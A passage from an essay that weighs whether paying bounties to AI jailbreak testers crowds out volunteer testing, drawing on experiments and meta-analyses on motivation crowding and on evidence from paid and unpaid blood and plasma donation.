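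Career hopes should have the opposite effect, at least at first. Ambitious beginners may do more free testing once a paid programme opens, because the free work helps them qualify for it. An observer could mistake the extra posts for crowding in, even if nobody enjoyed the work more than before. Bug hunters and open-source developers have a similar mix of motives and a much longer history of paid work.

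Most testers would fall into several rows of the table. The man who spent an hour or two on an idle question also said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." A job offer would give him one thing he wanted but might spoil another, and we can't tell from a single interview which effect would be larger.

Companies could learn more about testers' motives from the people who apply to their programs. For its jailbreak bounty, Anthropic asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it part-time or as a hobby, or hunted bounties full-time. Most of the people it invited had jailbroken models before. Because the question was about experience, the answers don't show whether a hobbyist wants the money or wants to try the new safeguards. If the form also asked why applicants tested models and how many unpaid hours they spent on it, the company could ask them all again a year later, including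 those it had turned away.

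## How payment can weaken a motive, in theory and in experiments

The worry that a bounty could spoil a hobbyist's fun is one version of premise 2, which holds that payment weakens the motives people already have. Psychologists and economists have proposed four main ways this could happen. Payment may make people feel controlled, suggest that a task is unpleasant, cast doubt on their generosity, or turn a favour into a sale. These explanations apply in different circumstances and predict different behaviour once the payment ends.

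### Feeling controlled

Around 1970, most psychologists expected a reward to increase an activity while the reward lasted, and the activity to return to its old level once the reward stopped. The psychologist Edward Deci thought it would fall below that level, and he tested the idea in three small experiments, published as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971).

Deci reasoned that people who do a puzzle for fun enjoy it partly because they feel they are doing it by choice. If someone pays them for each solution, they come to see the money as their reason for doing the puzzle. They feel less in charge, so they enjoy it less. The money may make up for this while it lasts, but afterwards they have less reason to continue than they had at the start.

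*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's experiments. In the first, 24 students came to three sessions on different days and fitted blocks together to match pictured shapes. Halfway through each session, the experimenter told them they could do more puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, then left the room for eight minutes. An observer secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles. In the second session, Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them the money had run out. Between the first session and the third, the paid group's free time on the puzzles fell more than the unpaid group's, but the difference was only marginally significant.

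The next experiment took place at a college newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. For three weeks, Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the formerly paid team barely improved and tended to miss more shifts. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result. In the last experiment, Deci praised some students for their puzzle-solving instead of paying them. Their interest held steady, while that of students who received no praise declined.

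Richard Ryan and his co-authors call the findings of these experiments "relatively shaky" and think a journal would very likely reject the paper today. Ryan has good reason to defend the experiments, since he and Deci spent decades developing Deci's theory together. He and his co-authors credit the paper mainly with a new way to measure intrinsic motivation, which is to count the time people spend on a task when they are free to do something else.

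Deci's follow-up studies in 1972 each took only one session. Payment for solving puzzles again reduced the time people spent on them afterwards, but payment for simply turning up did not. He concluded that people lose interest if a reward makes them feel controlled, and gain it if the reward shows them that they are good at the task. Payment for each solution mostly makes people feel controlled, whereas praise mostly makes them feel competent.

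Other researchers have found similar effects outside puzzles. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello with toddlers who were 20 months old on average. When an adult dropped something or couldn't reach it, the toddlers tried to help nearly 90% of the time. The researchers then gave some of them a toy cube for helping, thanked others, and gave the rest no response. When the children came back to the laboratory, those who had earned cubes helped less often than the others. This result suggests that rewards can weaken a wish to help as well as a liking for play, which is relevant to AI testing because some volunteers look for flaws out of concern about harm.

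### Payment as bad news about a task

A child who is offered money to read a book may conclude that the book is dull. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) presents an economic model of this inference. In the model, an employer knows how unpleasant a task is, and a worker has only a rough impression. If the task is unpleasant, the employer worries that the worker suspects it and offers a larger bonus. The worker understands this, so he takes a large bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

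Suppose a volunteer gets satisfaction worth $40 to her from an evening of testing. She thinks the effort is equally likely to be as bad as losing $20 or losing $50, an average of $35, so she is willing to test for free. A company then offers her $15, and she concludes that the work must be the more unpleasant kind. She accepts, because the satisfaction and the payment together are worth $55, which is more than $50. When the offer ends, she stops testing, because she now expects effort as bad as losing $50 in return for $40 of satisfaction. The company has paid for an evening she would have given for free, and it has lost the later ones.

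In the model, a larger bonus always brings more effort while it is on offer, and the harm comes afterwards. Bénabou and Tirole say the argument applies only if the employer knows something the worker doesn't and tends to offer more when that information is bad. If employers tend to offer more when the information is good, a bonus makes the task look more attractive and crowds motivation in.

One objection is that a worker who tries the task will find out what it is like. Bénabou and Tirole reply that he may be too discouraged to try it. Even if he does, he may learn little from one evening about what the next will be like, and some benefits take years to appear. These replies are stronger for a beginner than for someone who has done the work for a long time.

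In the model, employers offer the largest bonuses for work that people are least inclined to do. A researcher who compares bonuses with the amount of work done could therefore conclude that bonuses discourage people, even if every bonus increased effort. Similarly, if a $50,000 bounty attracts fewer valid reports than a $500 one, the most likely reason is that the $50,000 flaw is much harder to find.

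### Payment and reputation

People who work for free can gain a reputation for caring about others, and payment can put that reputation in doubt. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, wrote this down as a model in which each person chooses an amount of work, a, to make the following total as large as possible:

(va + vy·y)·a − C(a) + μa·E(va | a, y) − μy·E(vy | a, y)

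The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the payment for each unit of work.
- va is how much the person values contributing a unit of work for its own sake.
- vy is how much the person values money.
- C(a) is the cost of the effort.
- E(va | a, y) is other people's best estimate of va once they have seen how much the person works and know the rate of pay. E(vy | a, y) is their estimate of vy.
- μa is how much the person gains from looking generous, and μy is how much the person loses from looking greedy. Both increase with the number of people who are likely to see the work.

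When nobody gets paid, a person who does a lot of work must care about the cause. Once people are paid, the same amount of work could come from caring or from wanting money, so observers give less credit for it. If the lost reputation matters more to the person than the added income, they do less work than before.

The effect is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that effort costs a²/2, that generous people are neither more nor less fond of money than others, and that both traits follow a bell curve. Suppose also that nobody minds looking greedy, so μy is zero. The average amount of work is then

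V + M·y + μa / (1 + r²y²)

Here V and M are the averages of va and vy. The ratio r measures how much people differ in their desire for money relative to their generosity. The fraction 1/(1 + r²y²) is the weight that observers give to a person's work as evidence of generosity. It is 1 when there is no payment and falls toward zero as the payment rises.

The table uses invented figures, with V = 4, M = 1, r = 0.2 and μa = 15. Work is measured in hours per month.

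| Payment per hour | Hours due to generosity | Hours due to money | Hours due to reputation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| $5 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| $10 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| $15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

A payment of $5 an hour adds five hours of work done for money but removes seven and a half hours done for reputation, so the total falls. The company has to pay about $13 an hour to get back to the original 19 hours. In this example, a payment of $1 an hour raises the total slightly, to 19.4 hours, because observers hardly discount the work of someone who earns so little. If people also strongly dislike looking greedy, even a tiny payment can reduce the total.

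The result depends on how much people care about looking generous. If μa is 5 instead of 15, the totals in the table become 9, 11.5, 15 and 19.5, so every increase in pay brings more work. If nobody can see who does the work, μa is close to zero and the payment acts only as an incentive.

Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested this difference between public and private work in an experiment published in 2009. Participants pressed keys to earn donations for a charity, and some could also earn money for themselves. When the work was private, the extra money increased their effort. When they had to tell others how much they had earned for the charity, the money made little difference. This result fits the reputation model better than Deci's theory, since people could feel controlled by a payment whether or not anyone was watching.

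The two theories also lead to different predictions about what happens after a payment ends. The volunteers in the table are as generous at $5 as at $0, but they work less because paid work earns them less credit. If the company stops paying, observers give them full credit again and they go back to 19 hours. Deci would expect them to stay below 19.

Bénabou and Tirole note that the same equations can describe how people judge themselves. Someone who no longer remembers exactly why she did a good deed may judge her motives by what she did and what she earned for it, as an observer would. Payment could then make work less satisfying even when nobody else sees it.

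When a sponsor pays some contributors, observers may extend the same doubts to unpaid people who do similar work. Bénabou and Tirole point out that a sponsor has no reason to consider this harm when setting rewards, because the harm falls on people outside its programme. This effect would support premise 4 only if observers can't easily tell who was paid.

### When a favour becomes a sale

People usually try not to ask for too many favours, but they feel free to buy as much of something as they want. Putting even a low price on a favour may therefore change how people think they ought to behave.

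The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they were late, a teacher had to stay behind. After counting late pickups for four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change.

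Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. Once the fine began, the number rose steadily for a few weeks, and it averaged about 19 in the last four weeks of the fine. The centres then dropped the fine without explanation, and the average stayed at about 19 for the last four weeks of the study. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 in the first four weeks to about 8 in the last four.

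Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a kind teacher, and lost that guilt once they could pay for the extra time. They would then have kept arriving late after the fine ended because they still saw the teacher's time as a service, now free. Alternatively, parents who were often late may have feared, before the fine, that the centre would expel their child. The fine would have suggested to them that a charge of 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they would have remembered this after the charge ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not determine which explanation was right.

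The parents were receiving help, whereas volunteer testers give it, so a closer parallel is the experiment on volunteer fundraising in *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998). Israeli secondary-school students regularly go from door to door in pairs to collect money for charities. The researchers told all the pairs that the results would be made public. They offered 30 pairs no payment, another 30 pairs 1% of what they collected, and another 30 pairs 10%. The unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, those offered 1% collected 154, and those offered 10% collected 219.

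In the other experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions from a university entrance test. Each received 60 shekels for attending. One group of 40 received nothing more, while the other three groups received an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

| Payment per correct answer | Average score out of 50 | Students who scored below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
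| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Much of the fall from 28.4 to 23.1 came from students who barely tried. Eight of the 40 students paid 0.1 shekels got no answers right, compared with four of the unpaid students. Among those who scored at least 16, the paid students averaged 30.7 and the unpaid students 33.1, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

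Both experiments suggest that a very small payment can be worse than none, but the statistical evidence is weak. If payment had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the unpaid group and the lowest-paid group would have turned up about 9% of the time in the test and 10% of the time in the fundraising. Most researchers look for 5% or less. Students paid 1 shekel an answer did better on the test than unpaid students, whereas fundraisers on 10% did no better than volunteers. If premise 3 requires a payment to reduce the total amount of work, only the smallest payments met it.

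Gneezy and Rustichini then tested whether other students could predict these effects. Each of 53 students would earn 1 shekel for each question a test-taker got right, and could choose to give the test-taker 0.1 shekels of it. Forty-six chose to pay, which cost them money and brought worse results on average. In a similar test about the fundraisers, 19 of 25 students preferred a pair paid 1% to an unpaid pair. A company's staff could easily make the same mistake when they set a small bounty.

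Another common example is a Swiss survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee. They asked people in areas where the government was considering a nuclear waste site whether they would accept one in their community. According to Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 paper, support fell by half when the question included compensation. Some residents may have seen accepting the site as a civic duty and the money as a bribe. Others may have taken the offer as a sign that the government knew the site was dangerous. The fall in support fits both explanations, and people may not vote the way they say they would in a survey.

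### What the meta-analyses found

Single experiments with a few dozen students can't settle the matter, so researchers have combined the results of many. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) covered 128 studies in the most cited of these reviews, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They found that people who had received rewards spent less of their free time on the task afterwards than people who had not. The size of the effect depended on what people had to do for the reward.

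The researchers measured the effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of −0.40 is a moderate effect. If times follow a bell curve, about 66% of the unrewarded people spend longer on the task than the average rewarded person.

Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, repeated the exercise with 142 randomised laboratory experiments and got similar results:

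| Reward given for | d in Deci, Koestner and Ryan | d in Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback, with no payment | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Lehtivuori found no significant effect when people received a reward they had not expected, or one that did not depend on doing the task. In both meta-analyses, the effects were weaker when people rated their own interest than when researchers timed how long they spent on the task. Lehtivuori found a small positive effect (0.11) on self-reported interest when people earned the reward by doing well. People may spend less time on a task they still find enjoyable, or they may be poor judges of their own interest.

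Judy Cameron and her co-authors read much the same literature differently. Eisenberger and Cameron argued in 1996 that the harm from rewards was largely a myth, and Cameron and others maintained in 2001 that rewards do harm only in limited, easily avoided circumstances. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied that the 1996 paper contained wrong numbers and misclassified some experiments. Ryan and colleagues write as though this settled the dispute, but Lehtivuori describes it as ongoing. The two sides disagree less about bounties than about rewards in general. Both accept that an expected payment can reduce interest in an enjoyable task under some conditions, and they mainly disagree about how common those conditions are.

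Publication bias makes all these figures less certain. Journals and researchers tend to prefer striking results, so experiments that found no effect may never have been published. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) note in *Financial Incentives and Performance* that none of the psychology meta-analyses they reviewed corrected for this bias. The true effects could therefore be smaller than those in the table.

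Cala and colleagues made such a correction for the economics literature, using 1,568 estimates from 44 studies. A small study needs to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if small studies report systematically larger effects than big ones, some small studies with weaker results are probably missing. Cala and colleagues used this pattern to estimate what an extremely precise study would find. They looked at how well people performed, usually while the incentive was in place, and not at how interested people were afterwards.

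Economists had tended to report that money works. After correction for this bias, the effect of financial incentives on performance was close to zero in field experiments and 0.07 in laboratory experiments, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cala and colleagues suggest that payment may reduce people's enjoyment enough to roughly cancel the added incentive, that it may distract them from the work, or that the studies may have measured performance badly.

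This finding casts doubt on the price effect, which premise 3 compares with the loss of motivation. But it is an average over school grades, blood donation, games and jobs, and many participants were already doing the activity. It provides little guidance on how a $25,000 prize affects the number of people who look for a universal jailbreak. Other reviews have come to different conclusions about performance. Cala and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Weibel and co-authors, in which financial incentives reduced performance on interesting tasks, and a 2022 review by Kim and co-authors, based mostly on laboratory experiments, in which incentives improved it.

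Interest and payment may also affect different aspects of the work. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli and colleagues, 2014) combined 183 studies from schools, workplaces and sport, with more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people also had incentives, but less strongly when those incentives depended directly on performance. This suggests that a developer who offers bounties may get more reports but not better ones. These are mostly correlations, however, and people who enjoy a task may do it well partly because they are good at it.

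The most recent of these meta-analyses, *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025), is also the least favourable to premise 2. It combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conservation. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and after they ended, people on average conserved no less than they would have without payment. Unlike most of the puzzle experiments, these involved adults making the kind of decisions they faced in their own lives. But they made these decisions in games set up by researchers, and Vorlaufer and colleagues question how well the results carry over to real conservation programmes. The study is also better evidence about duty and concern for others than about enjoyment, because few people conserve forests for enjoyment.

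The effect of payment may also depend on how motivated people were to begin with. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) cites some evidence of this, and its starting prediction was that highly motivated people have more motivation to lose. Volunteer testers chose their activity, while most participants in laboratory experiments were assigned a task, so laboratory averages could understate the effect on volunteers.

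### Why the timing of the measurement matters

Some of these results look contradictory because payment can have one effect while it lasts and another once it stops, as in the example of the teacher offered $50 for each jailbreak. During the payment, a person's work depends on both the money and whatever is left of the original motive, but afterwards it depends only on that motive.

Deci's experiments measured only the effect after payment stopped. He never denied that money could get people to do more while it was on offer. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini measured the effect while people were being paid, so their results support premise 3 more directly. They suspected that students who had worked for 0.1 shekels would do even worse if they later took the same test unpaid, but they did not test this.

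Most psychology experiments are also very short. In many of them, people receive one reward and then have a few minutes of free time. Gneezy and Rustichini recall a 1975 objection from behaviourists that studying the long-term effects of rewards requires giving them repeatedly. Someone who has just solved puzzles for money for half an hour may also be tired of them, and could want to do more the next day. The longest follow-ups here are in the newspaper experiment, where Deci checked on the writers again the following semester, and the daycare study, where the researchers kept counting for four weeks after the fine. Neither is long enough to show whether a hobbyist would return to unpaid testing after a year of bounties.

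Even if a company never ends its bounty, the later effect would matter for flaws that the bounty doesn't cover and for other developers' models, which the same person might otherwise test for free. Gneezy and Rustichini say the early psychologists ignored the question of whether people who lose interest in a paid puzzle lose interest in that puzzle alone or in every puzzle they meet in a similar setting. If the loss is narrow, a hobbyist who gets paid for biology jailbreaks could still enjoy getting chatbots to write silly stories. Other developers could lose some of their free testing if the loss is broad.

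### Which explanations fit the search for flaws

Feeling controlled is the explanation that best fits paid safety testing. Testing a chatbot is interesting in much the same way as Deci's puzzles. Testers know about a bounty in advance, and they must produce a result to earn it, often on questions the developer has chosen. People who join such a programme may well enjoy testing less afterwards. The laboratory evidence suggests a moderate effect at most, and publication bias may have inflated it.

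For successful testers, however, easy checking should increase interest, according to Deci's theory. A developer can run a reported jailbreak and see whether it works, so an accepted report shows the tester that the attack was good. Unsuccessful testers learn that their attacks were not good, and they may be the majority. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 sent most reports back at the first stage.

Hobbyists who ignore a bounty have little reason to feel controlled by it. This explanation therefore supports premise 2 for people who take part in paid programmes, but it doesn't support premise 4, which is about people who don't.

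Payment is unlikely to persuade experienced testers, like most of those in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, that the work is unpleasant, because they already know what it is like. But a company knows more than outsiders about how strong its new safeguards are, so a very large reward could suggest that the chance of success is small. That might discourage some people and attract others who like a challenge. Companies also pay most for the flaws they consider most dangerous, so a volunteer who worries about harm could take a large bounty as evidence that testing is worthwhile. This would strengthen, or "crowd in", the volunteer's motivation.

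The effect of payment on reputation depends on what a tester wants to be known for. Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model is about looking generous, whereas many of the early jailbreakers wanted credit for being clever. A jailbreak works equally well whether or not someone paid for it, and winning a difficult contest is good evidence of skill. Payment should therefore do little harm to a reputation for skill, as long as the tester can talk about the finding. It could do more harm to people who want to be known as independent critics of AI companies, since their audience may suspect they have gone easy on a developer that pays them. A critic who posts findings openly and has never joined a paid programme is less open to this suspicion, because readers can see that no developer paid for the work.

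Of these explanations, the idea that payment turns a favour into a sale is the most likely to apply to people who receive nothing. Someone who finds a jailbreak by chance and emails it to the developer is doing the company a favour. If the company pays invited testers up to $35,000 for similar findings, she may start to feel that the company is getting her work too cheaply. Developers have created this situation by paying for some reports and asking for others without promising a reward. No experiment has tested how volunteers in AI respond. If they respond as the parents in Haifa did, ending the bounty would not bring them back, at least not within a few weeks.

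## Evidence from blood donation

*The Gift Relationship* (1970), by the British social researcher Richard Titmuss, popularized the claim that payment drives out volunteers. It compared the United States, which relied mostly on paid blood donors, with the United Kingdom, where donors gave for free. Later writers usually credit Titmuss with claiming that payment reduces both the supply and the quality of blood. If he was right about supply, premise 3 holds for blood, because payment loses more donations than it brings in.

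Titmuss may not have made the claim about supply. *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) attributes it to him, but *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) calls this a common mistake. According to Niza, Tung and Marteau, he predicted that paid blood would cost more per unit because paying systems wasted more blood and spent more on administration. He also thought payment would leave people less free to give out of concern for others. His evidence on motives included a survey of donors in the Soviet Union who had received incentives. Only 72% said they would continue without the payments, and only half said they would give as often. The payments may have weakened these donors' motives or attracted people who had never cared much about giving.

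He based his claim about quality on reports from American doctors that some paid donors had hidden drug addictions and infections. A person who sells blood has a reason to hide an illness, because admitting it could cost them the payment.

The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow replied to Titmuss in 1971 and 1972, and Niza and colleagues cite them among the critics who thought he had a narrow view of markets and too little evidence. Arrow asked why a market should make anyone less altruistic when people who want to give blood for free can still do so. Hardly anyone ran an experiment to test this for more than thirty years.

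### The Swedish experiment

Swedes must pass a health examination before they can give blood. Mellström and Johannesson offered this examination to 262 students at Gothenburg University who were not already donors. After a nurse gave a short talk, the researchers randomly assigned the students to three rooms. Students in the first room were offered no payment, those in the second were offered 50 kronor (about $7) for taking the examination, and those in the third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. Taking the examination, including the bus ride to the hospital, took about half an hour.

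| Offer | All who agreed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% | About a third |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% | About a third |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 44% | 53% | About a third |

Among women, the payment cut the share who agreed by almost half, a statistically significant fall. The share of all students who agreed fell from 43% to 33%, but this fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment as a whole doesn't establish that payment reduced supply.

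The result for women is weaker than it looks. Mellström and Johannesson had not predicted a difference between the sexes or designed the study to find one. Researchers who split a small sample after the fact will sometimes find a difference by chance. When Mellström and Johannesson adjusted for the students' field of study, the effect on women fell just short of statistical significance. Niza and colleagues report that larger studies have not found the same difference.

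The effect of the charity option is harder to explain by a dislike of being paid. Anyone who receives 50 kronor can give it to charity anyway, so the option adds nothing practical. Yet it brought the women's figure back to where it had been without payment, and 20 of the 26 women who accepted gave the money away. Mellström and Johannesson think this fits the theory that payment makes it harder to look generous. The students answered on paper, but those who refused left the room while the others stayed, so their neighbours could see what they had decided. When asked why they had refused, nobody in the paid group cited the money, but people who want to look generous are unlikely to say so.

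Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, studied a related idea, in which a blood donation leads to a gift of humanitarian aid and the donor never has to turn down money. They concluded that blood services and aid programmes could increase the blood supply at little extra cost by working together.

The Gothenburg students were also an unusual group. An ethics committee made the researchers say in advance that the study was about attitudes to blood donation, and 98 of the people who came had given blood in the past five years, so the researchers had to exclude them. Everyone received two lottery tickets worth 50 kronor for attending, so even the "unpaid" students had received something, although not for the examination.

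### Rewards at real blood drives

Most of the later experiments took place at working blood services and used gifts instead of cash. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed studies of actual donors in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. The studies covered 19 rewards, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. Eighteen of them increased donations, and the other, a free cholesterol test, had no effect. Where a study compared rewards of different values, the more valuable ones worked better, according to Macis in *When field studies diverge from lab experiments*.

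One of the Swiss trials is especially useful because it tracked donations after the reward ended. *Blood donations and incentives* (Goette and Stutzer, 2020) studied more than 10,000 previous donors. For three months, some received the usual invitation and others were offered a lottery ticket or a cholesterol test. WRVO (2013) reported that the ticket, worth a little over $5, raised the share who gave blood by about 5 percentage points, from about 42%. Most of the increase came from the less motivated donors. Goette and Stutzer found no offsetting fall in donations over the next fifteen months.

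Other evidence on how people behave after a reward is mixed. Italian law gives employees a paid day off when they donate blood, and *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors who lost this right kept giving more often than they otherwise would have. This looks more like habit, or crowding in, than damage to a motive. But in an early version of the American Red Cross gift-card experiment, people who unexpectedly received a card were less likely to give blood later than people who had received nothing (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, *Rewarding Altruism?*). This is odd, because unexpected rewards did no measurable harm in the psychology experiments that Lehtivuori combined.

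Niza and colleagues reviewed the evidence in the same year as Lacetera and his co-authors but came to a different conclusion. They accepted only published randomised experiments and found seven, with 93,328 participants. In the five they could combine, the odds that someone would give blood were 1.22 times as high with a reward as without one, but plausible values ranged from 0.91 to 1.63, so they concluded that rewards had no effect.

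This result is stronger evidence against crowding out than against rewards working. If 40% of people would give blood without a reward, the range means that between 38% and 52% would give with one, so a reward could cause a small loss or a large gain. The five studies did not include the Swiss lottery-ticket trial, because Niza and colleagues could not get its data in a usable form. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim counted how many rewards had worked, which can make weak results look stronger than they are, and some of the studies they counted were their own.

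Neither review supports premise 3 for small gifts. The difference between them is whether such gifts bring in more blood or merely cost money.

There is less evidence on the quality of donated blood. Reviews of older, non-experimental studies found that paid donors' blood more often carried viruses that transfusion can spread. Niza and colleagues found two experiments on the subject. In one, the share of rejected donations did not change when people received gift cards. In the other, the reward was a cholesterol test, and rejections increased slightly. All the participants in both had given blood before, whereas Titmuss worried mainly about the new donors whom money would attract. In most of the studies that Macis describes, people received the reward for turning up, even if the staff then sent them home, so the reward gave them no reason to lie about their health. Testers receive a bounty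 only if their report is accepted, so they have more reason to exaggerate what they have found.

### Why the studies disagree

Macis argues that what people say about rewards poorly predicts what they do. In surveys, cholesterol tests and health checks were among the most popular rewards, but offering a cholesterol test at real blood drives attracted no extra people. Niza and colleagues describe a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town. Donors said they would stop giving if they received 10 euros in cash, but nobody checked whether they would have.

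This explains why surveys and field trials disagree, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the Swedish experiment, because the students there made a real decision. Those who said yes got on a bus and had a blood test. Three quarters of the people examined at those times came from the experiment. Of everyone examined then and approved as a donor, 78% gave blood within a year, compared with 60% in the region generally. However, the students knew that researchers were watching. Donors in most of the field trials did not, so they may have cared less about how they looked.

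Another possible explanation is that payment discourages beginners but not regular donors. The Swedish students were beginners, while most participants in the Swiss and American trials had given blood before. Regular donors already know what giving is like, so they learn little from being offered a gift card. But a 1973 experiment by Upton found that compensation attracted people who had never given and put off those who had. Macis points out that Upton mentioned the compensation while recruiting, which may have affected who took part. When Niza and colleagues separated new donors from previous ones, rewards made no significant difference to either group. A blood service therefore has little reason to expect payment to discourage one group in particular.

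The difference between cash and gifts is a better explanation. Of the seven experiments in Niza and colleagues' review, only the Swedish one offered cash. The field trials mostly offered small gifts that nobody described as payment, and Macis suggests that donors took them as thanks. VoxEU's *Blood money doesn't pay* summarises a survey of 15 European countries that is consistent with this explanation. People who approved of paying donors were less likely to have given blood themselves, while those who approved of other rewards were at least as likely as anyone else to have given. However, this could simply mean that people who give for free dislike the idea of paying others.

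None of the studies in these reviews is a large field trial that offered some donors cash and others a gift of equal value. The case against cash therefore depends on one small experiment and on opinion surveys. This matters for AI testing because bounties pay cash and companies advertise the amount, while the trials in which rewards worked used T-shirts and gift cards.

### Donors who switched drives

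Even if a reward doesn't weaken anyone's motivation, it may attract people who would otherwise have donated elsewhere. Lacetera and colleagues measured this displacement in a 2012 study of American Red Cross blood drives, most of which offered no reward. Their records covered about 500,000 donations at about 14,000 drives in northern Ohio between 2006 and 2008. They also ran an experiment in which randomly chosen drives advertised gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15.

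Rewards increased donations at a drive by 15 to 20%, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Blood drives do better with incentives, says UTM professor*. But attendance fell at other drives held nearby or at about the same time, and it fell most at those that offered no reward. Lacetera and colleagues found that more valuable rewards drew more donors away from neighbouring drives. A substantial part of the increase at rewarded drives came from people who would have given blood anyway.

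Suppose a drive about the size of these usually draws 35 donors, but draws 42 when it offers $10 gift cards. Four of the extra seven would otherwise have donated at a drive in the next town. The cards cost $420, so the organiser divides by seven and thinks each extra donation cost $60. Only three donations are new, so the real cost is $140 each. The organiser can't see the mistake in the drive's own records, because the drop in donations appears in the next town's records.

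An AI company could not detect the same mistake from its own records. If the Ohio pattern holds for bounties, developers that pay nothing will lose the most testers, and they will lose more as bounties rise. A university group that relies on volunteers to test an open model is like a blood drive that offers no gift cards near one that offers $15 cards.

Some Ohio donors also changed when they gave in order to get a reward. Testers could similarly delay their reports. Someone who finds a jailbreak in May and expects a bounty in July has a reason to wait until then to report it, and the developer would lose two months in which it could have fixed the flaw.

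Displacement can be useful. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that organisations can use rewards to move volunteers to the times and places where they are most needed. A blood service with plenty of donors in one town and too few in another might benefit if some of them travelled. A bounty could similarly move testers from tests involving silly stories to tests involving biological weapons. But the Red Cross runs both drives and can decide whether the shift is worthwhile, whereas no AI developer is responsible for testing as a whole. *Incentives for prosocial activities* also suggests that, in many settings, such shifts deserve more attention than lost motivation does.

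### Paid plasma beside unpaid blood

Gift cards at blood drives provide little evidence for or against premise 4, which is about people who receive nothing. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, provides a better test. In some countries, companies pay people for plasma to make medicines, while blood services in the same towns ask for unpaid blood donations. Selling plasma is also more like contract work than giving blood for a gift card is, because people can give plasma far more often than blood and some rely on the income.

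If paying for plasma made people feel foolish for giving blood for free, unpaid blood donation would fall near new plasma centres. It would also fall if blood donors switched to selling plasma, even if their motives had not changed. A researcher can look for either effect by comparing the change in unpaid donations after a centre opens with the change in similar places that have no centre.

William English and Peter Jaworski, who teaches ethics and public policy at Georgetown University, found that unpaid blood donation had not fallen after paid plasma collection began in places in Canada and the United States. Jaworski also concludes in *Bloody Well Pay Them*, a report for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, that paying for plasma does not discourage unpaid blood donation. He recommends that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand allow such payment.

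This is the most direct evidence from blood against premise 4, and it also counts against displacement, since either would have reduced unpaid donations. It has weaknesses. Companies choose where to open and may prefer growing towns where donations would have risen anyway. A blood service may advertise harder when a paid competitor arrives. The total can also stay the same if new donors replace a few who took offense and stopped giving. Jaworski has campaigned for paid plasma for years, so confirmation from researchers with no position on the policy would strengthen the evidence considerably.

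Several countries allow both paid and unpaid collection, which makes a large and general crowding-out effect less likely. Jaworski (2023), in *The case for commercial compensated plasma collections*, lists Germany, Austria, Hungary, the Czech Republic and the United States as having at least a decade's experience with both together. If paid centres badly damaged blood donation around them, someone in these countries would probably have noticed, though a loss of a few per cent could have been missed.

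Canada's experience bears on premise 5, about whether paid work replaces what is lost. When a private company opened a plasma centre in Saskatoon and offered donors a $25 gift card, Canadian Blood Services, the national blood agency outside Quebec, refused to buy its plasma. The agency believed more Canadians would give plasma without payment, but it was already buying medicines made from the plasma of paid US donors. In 2019 Canada collected only about 17% of the plasma it needed for immune globulin, according to a Jaworski article quoted in *Peter Jaworski on paid and unpaid plasma donation in Canada* (2019). The agency later made an agreement with Grifols, a plasma company, for it to pay donors in provinces other than Quebec.

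According to the same account, paid American donors supply more than 60% of the plasma used for medicines worldwide. A paid system in Canada might have collected far more plasma than unpaid donors gave, even if payment had put off all of them. The figures show that there were too few volunteers to meet the need, but not how many a paid centre would put off.

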